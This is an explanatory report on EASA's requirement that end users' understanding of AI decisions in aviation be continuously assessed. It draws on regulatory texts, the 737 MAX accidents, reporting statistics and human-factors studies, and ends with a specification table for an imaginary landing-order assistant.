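# Assessing whether pilots, controllers and engineers understand AI decisions in aviation

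## What the regulator asks, and of whom

Aviation is adopting software that learns from data mainly to assist people in responsible jobs. It may suggest a diversion airport to a pilot, or warn a maintenance engineer that a part is likely to fail soon. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and drafts the EU's aviation safety rules, so it has to decide what evidence an organisation must provide before such a system enters service. Most of that evidence concerns the software and its data, but some concerns the people who use it, in particular whether the organisation keeps assessing their understanding of the system's decisions.

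EASA took the question from the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment checklist that an EU expert group published in 2020 for AI in every sector, but changed the verb from "survey" to "assess". A survey collects people's opinions of their own understanding, whereas an assessment needs some evidence that they do understand, which takes more work to collect.

### The people and the systems

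Issue 2 of EASA's Concept Paper on AI distinguishes "users" from "end users". "Users" is the broader term and includes anyone who designs, develops, monitors or decommissions the system. "End users" work with it directly in their jobs, and EASA's examples are flight crew, air traffic controllers, control room supervisors and maintenance engineers. A pilot may have seconds to act on an output. A control room supervisor, who decides how to split the airspace among the controllers on shift, might have half an hour, and an engineer can often go and look at the part. A single test of understanding therefore seems unlikely to suit all of them.

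What an end user needs to understand also depends on how much the system does by itself. EASA sorts systems into four levels of automation, summarised in EASA (2026). Level 0 software gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with an end user or feeding into a decision, as a program that cleans up sensor data in the background would. Level 1 software helps a person take in information, analyse it or make a decision. Level 2 systems carry out decisions or actions automatically under human oversight. An example would be a system that sends routine speed instructions to arriving aircraft while a controller watches and can overrule it. Level 3 is advanced automation that runs with little or no human intervention in real time, which would include a cargo drone that calls its remote pilot only when something goes wrong.

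EASA also divides the levels. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a mefby.vercel.app blog summary of EASA's latest draft, Level 1A covers systems that sharpen a person's perception, and Level 1B covers those that help a person choose a decision or action. The human still makes every decision in both. In Level 3B, no human takes part, so there is no end user to assess.

Developers are already demonstrating systems that fit the Level 1 description. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, which helps a flight crew organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. EASA picked it as one of ten finalists from 50 submissions to a competition in September 2026. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, wants the crew to be able to trace the software's reasoning and insists that the pilot still decides. These claims describe what the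 software offers, and the maker would have to find out separately whether crews follow the reasoning.

A simpler example is an imaginary assistant for an approach controller, who merges aircraft arriving from several directions into one line for the runway. The assistant has learned from years of recorded traffic at the airport, and it proposes a landing order that it updates as the traffic moves. The controller may follow, change or ignore this order, which makes the assistant a Level 1B system. Suppose it puts a small jet ahead of a heavy one that is nearer to the runway. This may be sound, because heavy aircraft leave strong turbulence behind them, a light aircraft following one needs a longer gap, and swapping the two can save time. The swap could also result from an error, such as a wind reading that is ten minutes out of date. The proposed order looks the same either way. A controller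 who understands the decision can tell which explanation is more likely, or at least knows what to check. Controllers can demonstrate this kind of comprehension, whereas their questionnaire answers about it are self-reports.

### Item G4.h

The question about understanding is item G4.h in Annex 5 of Issue 2, where EASA works through ALTAI requirement by requirement. EASA calls each requirement a gear, and G4.h comes under explainability in the fourth gear, transparency. ALTAI's version begins "Do you continuously survey" and goes on to users' understanding of the system's decisions. EASA instead asks the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) "Do you continuously assess the end users" and then "if they understand the decision(s) of the AI-based system?"

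For each item, EASA lists the related objectives from its concept paper. The only one listed for G4.h is SA-03, on continuous safety assessment, which involves collecting and analysing in-service data to check that the system stays as safe as was assumed when it was approved. In a two-sentence rationale, EASA reasons that understanding the decisions "might contribute" to the end user's ability to monitor events in service, and so to detect potential issues or a trend towards poorer performance. It then explains its choice of verb by saying that in aviation "there is no way to survey but to assess" what the end user understands.

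This is thin support for a demanding question, since "might contribute" commits EASA to very little. The remark about the verb could mean at least two things. EASA may only mean that aviation doesn't customarily let professionals grade themselves, since pilots and controllers keep their licences by passing checks. Or it may mean that self-report is no good as safety evidence, a much stronger claim that would need support from outside the document. EASA offers no such support for either reading.

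EASA's choice of SA-03 for G4.h is more informative than its rationale, because it groups the end user's understanding with the monitoring of the system in service. EASA also links SA-03 to the items on the quality of the input data (G4.b) and of the outputs (G4.e). Seen this way, a controller who understands the landing-order assistant is one means of detecting that it has gone wrong, and the assessment checks whether that means works. EASA does not link G4.h to the objectives it uses for two other items about end users. For G4.g, on whether the applicant explained the decisions to them, it points to its operational explainability objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-16, under which explanations should be timely, clear and suitably detailed. For G4.j, on telling them about the system's purpose and limitations, it points largely to training.

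For input and output quality, EASA also lists objectives on data recording and monitoring, so the applicant knows roughly what to build. But for G4.h it prescribes no method, test format or pass mark, and no interval to define "continuously". EASA also doesn't say who should do the assessing, which could turn out to be the most awkward omission. The applicant may be a manufacturer, while the end users work for an airline or an air navigation service provider, and a manufacturer cannot simply require another company's controllers to take a test.

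EASA kept G4.h deliberately and made it more demanding. Elsewhere in the same annex, it removed an ALTAI question about communicating the system's benefits, because the matter has no bearing on safety risk, and another about using publicly available state-of-the-art tools, because it found that too prescriptive for aviation. EASA does not say why it left the method open, but it may also have wanted to avoid prescription.

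In G4.h, "decision(s)" has to include any output that the end user must act on or supervise, whether the system recommends an action or carries it out. EASA writes "decision(s) or recommendation(s)" in several neighbouring items but only "decision(s)" in this one, so a literal reading would exclude the landing-order assistant, which only recommends. That reading is hard to defend. EASA wrote Issue 2 partly for Level 1 systems, where the human always makes the final decision, and a literal reading would exclude nearly all of them from G4.h.

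### How far the documents bind anyone

G4.h is currently not binding, because Issue 2 is guidance. EASA published it in March 2024 as a step on its AI roadmap, for systems at Levels 1 and 2. The agency is turning this guidance into rules through rulemaking task RMT.0742, whose terms of reference list many aviation regulations, including those on aircrew and air traffic controller licensing. A duty to check comprehension could therefore end up in the rules for licences and training rather than those for product approval, which would at least settle who has access to the controllers.

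The task has produced one proposal so far. On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft rule open to public comment. It contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes it as the first step of the rulemaking task, with a three-month consultation. Comments closed slightly later than that, in March 2026. When Ryan checked the agency's rulemaking system in September 2026, the proposal was still awaiting EASA's responses to the comments. A further proposal, meant to apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation, had not yet appeared.

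Meanwhile, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. According to its announcement (EASA, 2026), the new issue adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and symbolic AI, which reasons over explicit knowledge. EASA's consultation page still listed the document as "Proposed" on 5 December 2026, so Issue 2 remains the latest final issue.

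The March 2024 wording of G4.h is the reliable one for now, because EASA's public descriptions of the two later texts do not establish whether the item survives in them. Neither the agency's page for the NPA nor its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions it. The material around it seems to have moved. In slides on the NPA, EASA keeps some of its ethics objectives as they were and moves others, including over-reliance on the system, which goes to the part on human factors. EASA could have moved comprehension too, or dropped it. The questions that EASA recommended to other authorities in September 2026 give a faint hint of its priorities. They cover how an applicant handles explanations, training and override, and whether the human role is realistic, but not whether end users have understood the explanations.

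### The AI Act behind the rules

EASA is writing rules now partly because of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 of the Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable overseers to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor its operation so that they can detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. All of these requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

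Article 14 covers understanding and the detection of faults in a single point, and EASA also connects them in its rationale for G4.h. However, the Act requires only that overseers "are enabled" to understand. A provider could argue that a clear display and a good manual achieve this. G4.h also requires a check of whether people did understand, which Article 14 does not expressly require. The Act is more helpful on who should act, because it distinguishes measures that the provider builds into the system from measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out. For the landing-order assistant, the manufacturer could design the assessment and the air navigation service provider could run it on its own controllers.

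Outside aviation, too, it is unclear how an authority would verify compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives Article 14 as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle, partly because the article's sub-requirements concern the overseer's state of mind, such as properly understanding the system's limits.

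Article 14 affects aviation indirectly. Civil aviation is one of the sectors listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, to which only a few of the Act's articles apply directly, and Article 14 is not among them. However, Article 108 amends Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the basic law of European civil aviation, in six places. In the text given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, each amendment has the same core requirement. When the European Commission adopts more detailed aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components, it must take into account the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which include Article 14. "Take into account" is weaker than "apply", so the Commission and EASA can restate human oversight in aviation's own terms. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt to do this.

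The six places did not cover all of aviation's rulemaking powers. In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that adds the same duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes this as a technical correction that does not change aviation's own authorities or approval procedures. The law entered into force on 27 July, as AKOS (2026) had announced, and Article 108 began to apply the same day.

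The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also changes what counts as a safety component, and the landing-order assistant is a borderline case. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, service efficiency or similar purposes does not qualify. A vendor might well describe the assistant that way, because it reduces delay and the controller remains responsible for keeping aircraft apart. But a system does qualify, whatever its purpose, if its failure would endanger health and safety. A poor landing order can put a light aircraft close behind a heavy one at a busy moment, and whether that endangers anyone depends on whether the controller notices in time. A vendor who argues that the controller would notice is relying on the controller's comprehension, and would need some evidence of it.

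## How users' understanding can reveal faults in service

When a controller spots a bad landing order from the assistant and changes it, the aircraft on that approach are safe, but the fault remains in the assistant and may cause the same error on another shift. The catch helps with continuous safety assessment only if people who can repair the system learn of it. The controller must expect a certain output, notice that the actual one is different, work out whether the assistant or the expectation is wrong, and report it. Analysts must then pool that report with others and see that such cases are becoming more common. Understanding helps with some of these steps much more than with others.

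### From one odd output to a trend

Suppose the controller looks at the radar and expects the heavy aircraft to land first because it is nearer. This expectation can be rough, but the controller has to form it independently of the assistant, because people tend to reason from a proposed order once it is on the screen. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) lists such ordering effects, in which people favour an AI recommendation because of when it appears, among the mechanisms of over-reliance. A controller in heavy traffic may not form any expectation beforehand, and one who has never sequenced arrivals without the assistant may not be able to.

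A controller with a clear expectation may still not compare it with the output. After months of good suggestions, checking each one feels like wasted effort, and mostly it is. Bach and colleagues point out that people have a limited capacity to process information, which can lead them to accept wrong suggestions. EASA regards systems that could create over-reliance as unacceptable in aviation, and distinguishes over-reliance from ordinary reliance by whether the end user can still oversee the system. It is difficult to keep reliance from becoming over-reliance, because the good record that justifies relying on a system also weakens the habit of checking it. A controller who distrusts the assistant and ignores it altogether will also fail to notice when it gets worse.

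Comprehension probably matters most when a controller has seen a mismatch and must decide whether they or the assistant is wrong. For example, a controller who knows that the assistant uses the wind to estimate arrival times can check whether its estimates are wrong for every aircraft from the same direction, as they would be if the wind reading were old. A controller who doesn't know this may assume the assistant is right and let a real fault pass, or may mistake a sound but surprising arrival order for a fault. Both mistakes affect what the analysts eventually see.

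Somebody then has to record what the user noticed. Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 obliges aviation professionals to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to safety, but an AI suggestion that a controller saw and rejected may not seem to qualify. It had no consequences, and the controller is already busy with the next aircraft. Some people also fear that a report will harm them or a colleague. Those who do report may write only "bad sequence, ignored", which gives an engineer almost no information about the fault.

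Pooling reports moves the problem from the controller to people who may never have seen the traffic. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects a single output, from systemic oversight, in which developers or others watch performance over many tasks and retrain or redesign the system. Reports carry information from the first to the second. But if each air navigation service provider keeps its own reports, a manufacturer that may supply twenty airports never sees them together. Reports can also be hard to match because controllers describe the same fault differently. EASA (2025) has presented software tools that check occurrence records and propose a risk category for each. These should make pooling easier, but they cannot supply details that the reporter left out.

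### The 737 MAX crews

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had to judge a function nobody had told them about. This function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional software that followed a fixed rule and used no machine learning. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, MCAS activated in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when either of two sensors showed the nose too high relative to the airflow. It then moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. If the pilots countered this with their trim switches and the high reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again after five seconds.

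On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air crew flew one of these aircraft to Jakarta with a sensor that read 21 degrees wrong. MCAS activated repeatedly. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, KNKT, found that the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise and understand the problem. They stopped it by switching off the electric trim. After landing, the captain reported disagreements between the airspeed and altitude readings, but not that the stall warning had shaken the control column throughout the flight or that the crew had needed to cut out the trim. The duty manager thought the problem was routine. The safety department did not process the report until office hours the next day, and by then another crew had taken off in the same aircraft, met the same fault and crashed, killing all 189 people on board. According to FlightGlobal's account of the inquiry, not knowing about the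 earlier flight made the second crew less able to predict and prepare for the problem.

Neither the flight manual nor the training mentioned MCAS. Knowing about it would probably have helped the first crew explain what they had seen, and might have persuaded them that the next crew needed to hear about it. But this doesn't fully explain the gap in their report, because they could have written that the column had been shaking, or which switches they had used, without knowing about MCAS. KNKT suggests that insufficient training in recognising hazards played a part. In December 2018 only about 5 percent of Lion Air's safety reports concerned hazards, and most of the others described events that had already happened. The aircraft also lacked a working alert for disagreement between the two sensors, so the crew could not report the one message that would have led engineers to the right repair.

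Pooling had already failed on a smaller scale. In the days before, warning flags had appeared on the captain's speed and altitude displays. The flight data recorder held three instances, but crews had logged only two. Lion Air's maintenance contractor treated a problem as repetitive once it had occurred three times in 30 days, so the missing log entry kept the logged count below that threshold. An engineer still replaced the sensor, citing a repetitive problem, but the replacement had the 21-degree error.

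### What recorded data can and cannot catch

The Lion Air recorder held most of what the crews left out of the log, but nobody routinely compared the two. EASA's objectives on continuous safety assessment are meant to make such comparisons routine. Under SA-02, the applicant identifies which data to record. Under SA-03, the applicant defines "metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods" before the system enters service, to confirm that the design assumptions still hold. For the landing-order assistant, the metric might be the share of proposed orders that controllers change. The applicant could set a target of 5 percent and a threshold of 8 percent, evaluate the figure monthly, and investigate whenever it crosses the threshold.

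EASA wants the data to help find root causes and to include near misses as well as accidents. For aircraft, it suggests building on existing maintenance requirements. It says other fields still need their own guidance, so the maker of an air traffic control tool has no settled method to follow. SA-03 does not mention what end users understand and includes them only indirectly, as a source of the incident data.

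Much of the monitoring is automatic. Every machine-learning component has an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which it is designed to work. EXP-05 requires the system to monitor whether the range and distribution of its inputs stay inside the ODD. A wind speed of 900 knots would be out of range. If a new airline doubled the share of light aircraft at the airport, each arrival would still be in range, but the distribution would have shifted. EXP-06 requires the system to monitor whether its outputs stay within specified performance limits. Under EXP-09, the applicant provides the means to record what the system did and how the end user interacted with it, in enough detail to reconstruct a deviation and follow trends over time. The organisation using the system can then monitor its own operations, while the applicant looks for drift in the inputs.

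These records are better than people's observations for detecting small, steady changes. If the assistant's predicted arrival times become two seconds less accurate each month, no controller will notice, but a program that compares predictions with actual landing times will. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that its proposed rules prevent safety-related AI from learning continuously in service. But a fixed model may still become less accurate over several years as the airport's traffic, procedures and aircraft types change.

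A person who knows the context catches a different set of faults. Suppose a pilot has just told the controller by radio that a passenger is seriously ill. The assistant does not receive radio calls, so it proposes to land that aircraft sixth. Every input is inside the ODD and the output is within its limits, but the landing order is unsound, meaning that a competent expert with all the relevant facts would reject it. The old wind reading from the earlier example is similar if the value is plausible, since the controller may have heard three pilots report something different. A well-designed system could check the age of the reading, but only if its designers had thought of it. EASA says that accident investigators may need voice communications, and even images of what the end user did at the workstation, to reconstruct an event, so some of the facts that matter are outside the system's own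 data.

A log can show that controllers changed 9 percent of proposed orders last month instead of 5 percent, but not why the share rose. The assistant may have got worse, or a group of new controllers may trust it less. To find out which, somebody who understood the rejected orders has to explain what was wrong with them.

### How many reports a fault needs

This invented example shows how much controllers' understanding can affect the chance of seeing a trend. The assistant makes 12,000 suggestions a month, of which 1 percent, or 120, are unsound. Then something changes at the airport and the unsound share rises to 2 percent, or 240. Controllers report a quarter of the unsound suggestions they recognise. If they recognise 60 percent of the unsound suggestions, the analysts receive 18 reports a month before the change and 36 after it. If they recognise 20 percent, the reports rise from 6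 to 12.

Reports double in both cases, but counts also vary by chance. If the reports are independent, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical scatter around the average) is the square root of the average. For an average of 18, the standard deviation is about 4.2, so the rise to 36 is more than four standard deviations. The rise from 6 to 12 is only about two and a half, because the standard deviation there is about 2.4.

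| | Controllers recognise 60% | Controllers recognise 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly reports, before and after | 18 and 36 | 6 and 12 |
| Chance of the higher count, or more, if nothing has changed | About 1 in 8,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Reports needed to trigger an alarm | 30 | 13 |
| Chance that the alarm goes off in the first month after the change | 86% | 42% |

The alarm in the table is the lowest count that would occur by chance in fewer than one month in a hundred. A threshold of one month in 50 would give too many false alarms, because an analyst who follows two dozen airports would see such a month at one of them about every two months with nothing wrong. The analyst could instead wait for more reports. Over three months, the controllers who recognise 20 percent of unsound suggestions submit 18 reports before the change and 36 after it, the same numbers the other controllers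 submit in one month. In this example, poorer recognition delays detection, and the assistant makes 240 unsound suggestions in each month of the delay.

This arithmetic leaves out false alarms. Suppose that controllers also mistake 1 percent of the sound suggestions for unsound ones and report a quarter of those, which adds about 30 reports a month. The totals then rise from about 48 to 65 in one case and from about 36 to 41 in the other, and the second rise is smaller than the ordinary monthly scatter. Controllers' ability to judge whether they or the system is wrong can therefore matter as much as their ability to notice unsound suggestions. Real reports are also less independent than the Poisson calculation assumes, because one bad afternoon can produce ten of them, so a small rise is even harder to interpret.

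Reporting matters as much as recognition in the formula. Controllers who recognised only 20 percent but reported three quarters of those cases would also send 18 reports and then 36. A manager might therefore gain more by simplifying the reporting form than by retraining the staff.

The manager cannot interpret the number of reports without some idea of what share of errors the controllers recognise. If growing reliance on the assistant cut recognition from 60 to 30 percent while the unsound share of its output doubled, the reports would stay at 18 a month and the manager would not see the change. A good training course could triple the reports while the assistant stayed the same. This seems a better argument for assessing understanding continuously than the one EASA gives. A single assessment at the start would miss a later fall in recognition, though measuring recognition requires a test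 with known errors in it.

### Whether understanding helps people catch errors

All of this assumes that people who understand a system better recognise more of its errors. In its rationale, EASA says only that understanding "might contribute", and the experiments suggest this caution is justified.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some participants could see how the model worked, for example that it added $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and practically the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was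 presented.

Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so by that measure they understood it. Near the end, the researchers showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. Those who could see the workings corrected this error less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

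The harm from transparency did not appear in the third experiment, in which participants had estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. The fourth experiment tested one possible explanation, that the display of the model's workings had distracted people from the odd apartment. The harm appeared again, but it essentially disappeared among participants who also saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms.

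These were laypeople with a few minutes' practice, and a controller who has sequenced traffic for fifteen years would be less likely to overlook a detail as unusual as the third bathroom. The result still counts against a simple reading of EASA's premise, because being able to predict the model did not mean that people could catch its mistakes. The two remedies also fit the chain described above. Estimating first gives people their own expectation, and ODD monitoring could warn them about an unusual case. An approach controller can't write down a landing order before every suggestion, but a maintenance engineer often has time to inspect a part before reading the prediction.

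Newer studies have mixed results. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants fact-checked claims with advice from an AI system that was sometimes wrong, and they could consult the underlying evidence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to report the same experiment, found that participants considered explanations more helpful than none. Some caught errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence, and one wrote that reading explanations sometimes exposed faults in the AI's logic. But participants said they used the explanations somewhat less often when the AI was wrong (48.1 percent), and there were errors to catch, than when it was right (55.5 percent).

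Explanations can draw people's attention away from the decision being explained. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that participants welcomed explanations but accepted the recommendations about as often with them as without. Eye tracking showed their attention moving from the shift plan they were meant to judge to the explanation. They seem to have read the explanation instead of checking the plan. Other people do not read explanations at all. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not study every explanation in detail, although the researchers had assumed they would.

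The explanation may also be false. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people identified birds with AI support, and incorrect explanations made them less accurate, especially if they were not experts. In a similar task with architectural styles, the harm persisted when participants later worked alone. This is worrying for aviation because it suggests that a bad explanation can distort the independent expectations users need to notice the next fault. However, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites work in which causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong.

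None of these experiments involved pilots or controllers, and most of them varied the explanation rather than measuring what people had understood. They therefore cast more doubt on the assumption that explanations help people detect faults than on the value of understanding. Some kinds of understanding may also be more useful than others. The apartment buyers knew how the model calculated a price, but they would have avoided the mistake if they had realised that it did not compare the number of bathrooms with the number of bedrooms. Similarly, a controller may gain more from knowing that the assistant has no access to radio calls than from seeing how heavily it weighs the wind.

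### Whether reliability makes understanding unnecessary

A manufacturer might reply that the money would be better spent on making the assistant reliable. Pilots do not know how every program on board works, and they depend on developers to test those programs properly. People are bad at monitoring things that rarely fail, so a system that needs its users to catch its mistakes is perhaps not ready for service.

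EASA accepts much of this. It treats learning assurance, its term for evidence that the data and training produced the intended behaviour, as a prerequisite, and considers explainability impractical without it. It will also initially refuse machine-learning components at the highest levels of criticality, partly because methods for meeting some of its requirements at those levels do not exist yet. The agency does not seem to be proposing that alert controllers can make up for an unreliable system.

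A proof of reliability rests on assumptions, and some of these may be about the users. Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", the second lowest of four categories. According to the NTSB, Boeing based that rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it at once. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement but not the faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not face the other alerts that came with a sensor fault. The rating then allowed Boeing to omit two more rigorous analyses, according to KNKT. The reliability argument therefore depended on the pilots' comprehension, which nobody had checked under realistic conditions.

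Counting reports is less useful when a system is highly reliable. If only one suggestion in 10,000 were unsound, the assistant in the invented example would make about one unsound suggestion a month. Even controllers who recognised 60 percent of them would send about two reports a year, and a doubling to four could easily be chance. Counting therefore works best for the moderately reliable advisory tools that EASA is likely to approve first. With a very reliable system, analysts may have only one report to study, and its value depends on whether the controller understood enough to say what was wrong.

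## What a user has to understand

If the controller tells an assessor that they understand why the small jet is first, they may mean that they read the new order correctly, that they remember heavy aircraft leave turbulence behind them, or that they feel confident enough to go along with the order. The assessor can't score "understands the decision" until someone has split it into things a person can get right or wrong.

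Six things cover most of what G4.h could reasonably mean. The controller needs to know what the assistant has proposed, which here is moving the small jet from second place to first. They need to know why it proposed this order, and how it behaves in general, including which facts it uses and which it ignores. They also need to know where it stops being reliable, and what it would propose if the facts changed, for example if the jet were two minutes further away. Last, they have to judge whether to accept this order. The other five matter mainly because they help with that judgement, though a controller can sometimes judge without them. For example, a controller who has just heard about a sick passenger on the radio can reject the order without knowing anything about turbulence.

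### Mental models and situation awareness

A mental model is a person's general idea of how something works. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of research on people working with AI by a US National Academies expert committee, points out that mental models let people anticipate what will happen next. It distinguishes them from situation models, which people have to keep updating, whereas mental models are fairly stable. A controller's mental model of the assistant might include the fact that it uses the wind to estimate arrival times, while the situation model would include the fact that the current wind reading is ten minutes old. The controller needs both facts to suspect that the arrival order is wrong.

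Situation awareness is the usual name for knowing what is going on around you. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels in 1988, and the National Academies use her definition. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things, such as the jet's new position and the time of the wind reading. Level 2 is comprehending what they mean, here that the arrival estimates are probably wrong. Level 3 is projecting what will happen, perhaps that the heavy aircraft will be too close to the jet in three minutes. Endsley's "comprehension" is narrower than what an assessor would look for under G4.h, which includes all three levels and the mental model behind them.

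In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance, but that count leaves out any studies that looked for a link and found none. The levels also help diagnose problems. A controller who didn't notice that the wind reading was old may need a better display, while one who noticed but drew no conclusion may need better training.

### Trust, acceptance and satisfaction

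Controllers can trust an AI assistant, accept it and be satisfied with it without understanding it. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023), a literature review from the German Aerospace Center, defines trust as a belief in the reliability, truth, ability or strength of someone or something. Technology acceptance is people's willingness to adopt and use a technology, which depends partly on ease of use and social influence. Satisfaction is how much users like the explanations they get. A controller who doesn't know how the assistant works might still trust it because it has worked well for eight months, accept it because everyone else on the shift uses it, and like its explanations because they are short.

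Understanding a system can also lower trust in it, since a controller who learns that the assistant receives no radio calls has good reason to trust it less in some situations. But Theis and colleagues found that information about a system's limits and possible failures can increase trust and acceptance. A rise or fall in trust after a training course is therefore hard to interpret. According to the National Academies, explanations can raise trust, and with it the risk of over-reliance, even when they contain no substantial new information. The committee adds that a system may gain trust just by using the field's terminology, so an assistant that phrases its output as a controller would might seem more competent than it is.

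### What EASA expects of an explanation

EASA sets eight objectives for explanations to end users, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-17. One of its examples of a Level 1B system is an improved final approach sequence, so the objectives apply to a system very like the landing-order assistant.

For each output that matters to a task, the applicant first works out what explanation the user needs (EXP-10). The explanation must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11) and relevant (EXP-12). EASA counts an explanation as relevant if the receiver can use it "to assess the appropriateness of the decision / action as expected".

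This is the most useful sentence in the set, because it measures an explanation by what people can do with it. An assessor could show controllers a mixture of sound and unsound landing orders, half of them with explanations. The explanations fail EXP-12 if they don't help the controllers tell sound orders from unsound ones, however clear everyone finds them. EASA does not specify such a test, and it leaves unclear whose expectations "as expected" refers to. Still, an applicant would probably have to test users somehow to show relevance in this sense.

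EASA suggests six kinds of content that an explanation might include. For the landing-order assistant they could look like this:

- **Goals:** the order should keep the total time on the runway short.
- **Training background:** the assistant learned from traffic recorded before a new airline moved in.
- **Usual reasoning:** it gives a lot of weight to the gaps needed behind heavy aircraft.
- **Context:** it took account of this wind and these eight arrivals.
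- **Strategy:** it delays one flight by two minutes to save five minutes overall.
- **Sources:** the wind comes from a sensor beside the runway, and the aircraft's own reports play no part.

The list does not directly include where the system is likely to fail, although users may be able to infer some of this from the training background. EASA covers part of it in separate objectives on warning users about unsafe operating conditions and training them to handle such warnings. The National Academies say users need to understand the system's limits, its likely errors and its confidence in its output. They cite an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016) in which people worked with a software agent's recommendations. Adding the agent's reasoning to the display improved correct acceptance by 11 percent and correct rejection by 12 percent. Then adding its uncertainty improved correct acceptance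 by only 2 percent, but correct rejection by 14 percent. Showing how sure the system is may therefore help users catch faults more than giving further detail about its reasoning.

An explanation with all six kinds of content would take too long to read on a busy approach. Under EXP-13, the applicant should therefore choose a level of detail that suits the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's general trust in the system. EASA describes this choice as a trade-off, since a long explanation takes mental effort to read and a very short one may not help the user understand. EASA also expects users who trust the system to accept less detail, while distrustful users may ask for more. This is a little worrying, because a designer who followed it would give trusting users the least information for checking the system, although they are the least inclined to check it.

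The next three objectives reduce the trade-off. Where the system can be customised, users should be able to set the level of detail (EXP-14). The applicant has to decide when an explanation appears (EXP-15). EASA wants the crew to know before a system lowers the landing gear, for example, because lowering it changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation can wait until afterwards. The applicant also has to make further explanation available on request (EXP-16).

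*Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces* (Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for the control tower at Alicante in Spain that puts arrivals and departures on a single runway in order. A machine-learning model estimates how many seconds remain until each arriving aircraft lands, and a conventional optimisation program then looks for the sequence that uses the runway for the shortest total time.

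The designers arranged the system's explanations by how long they take to absorb. An overview of the traffic should take less than five seconds, and the sequence with the main reason for any change less than ten. The data behind a change takes up to a minute. After the shift, reading a log of all the changes takes one to five minutes, and supervisors can use the log for detailed reviews. Controllers told the designers early on that they wanted to choose the level of detail according to the traffic.

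The standard explanation for an aircraft's place in the sequence is the phrase "Expected time to use the runway", followed by the time. Anyone can read it in two seconds, but it leaves out that the program minimises total runway time and that the result depends on an estimate of each arrival. A controller who already knows this can compare the time with the radar picture and suspect the estimate if the two disagree. Other controllers learn little from it beyond the sequence itself.

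EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for what users learn in training about how a system works, which they later use to explain to themselves what it has just done. The National Academies similarly expect that in fast-moving work, people will have to decide mostly from the live display and will use explanations to improve their mental models for next time. The usefulness of a short explanation therefore depends on the user's training. People forget what they learned, and a software update can make that knowledge wrong without changing anything on the screen, so it needs to be checked again after the initial course.

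### A specification for the landing-order assistant

The table below restates the six things a user has to understand as statements that an assessor could test for the imaginary assistant. Seeded errors are unsound orders that the assessor deliberately puts into the test.

| What the user understands | The approach controller | The control room supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| What the output says | Names the aircraft that moved, and its new place, within five seconds of a change | Finds in the shift log how many orders controllers changed, and when |
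| Why the assistant gave it here | Gives the main reason for a swap and points to the data behind it | Identifies what a group of rejected orders has in common, such as the wind direction |
| How the assistant generally behaves | Sorts ten kinds of information into those it uses and those it ignores | Describes how its orders affect each controller's workload in heavy traffic |
| Where it stops being reliable | Picks out, from ten situations, those in which its orders need extra checks | States when to take it out of use, for instance after a wind sensor fails |
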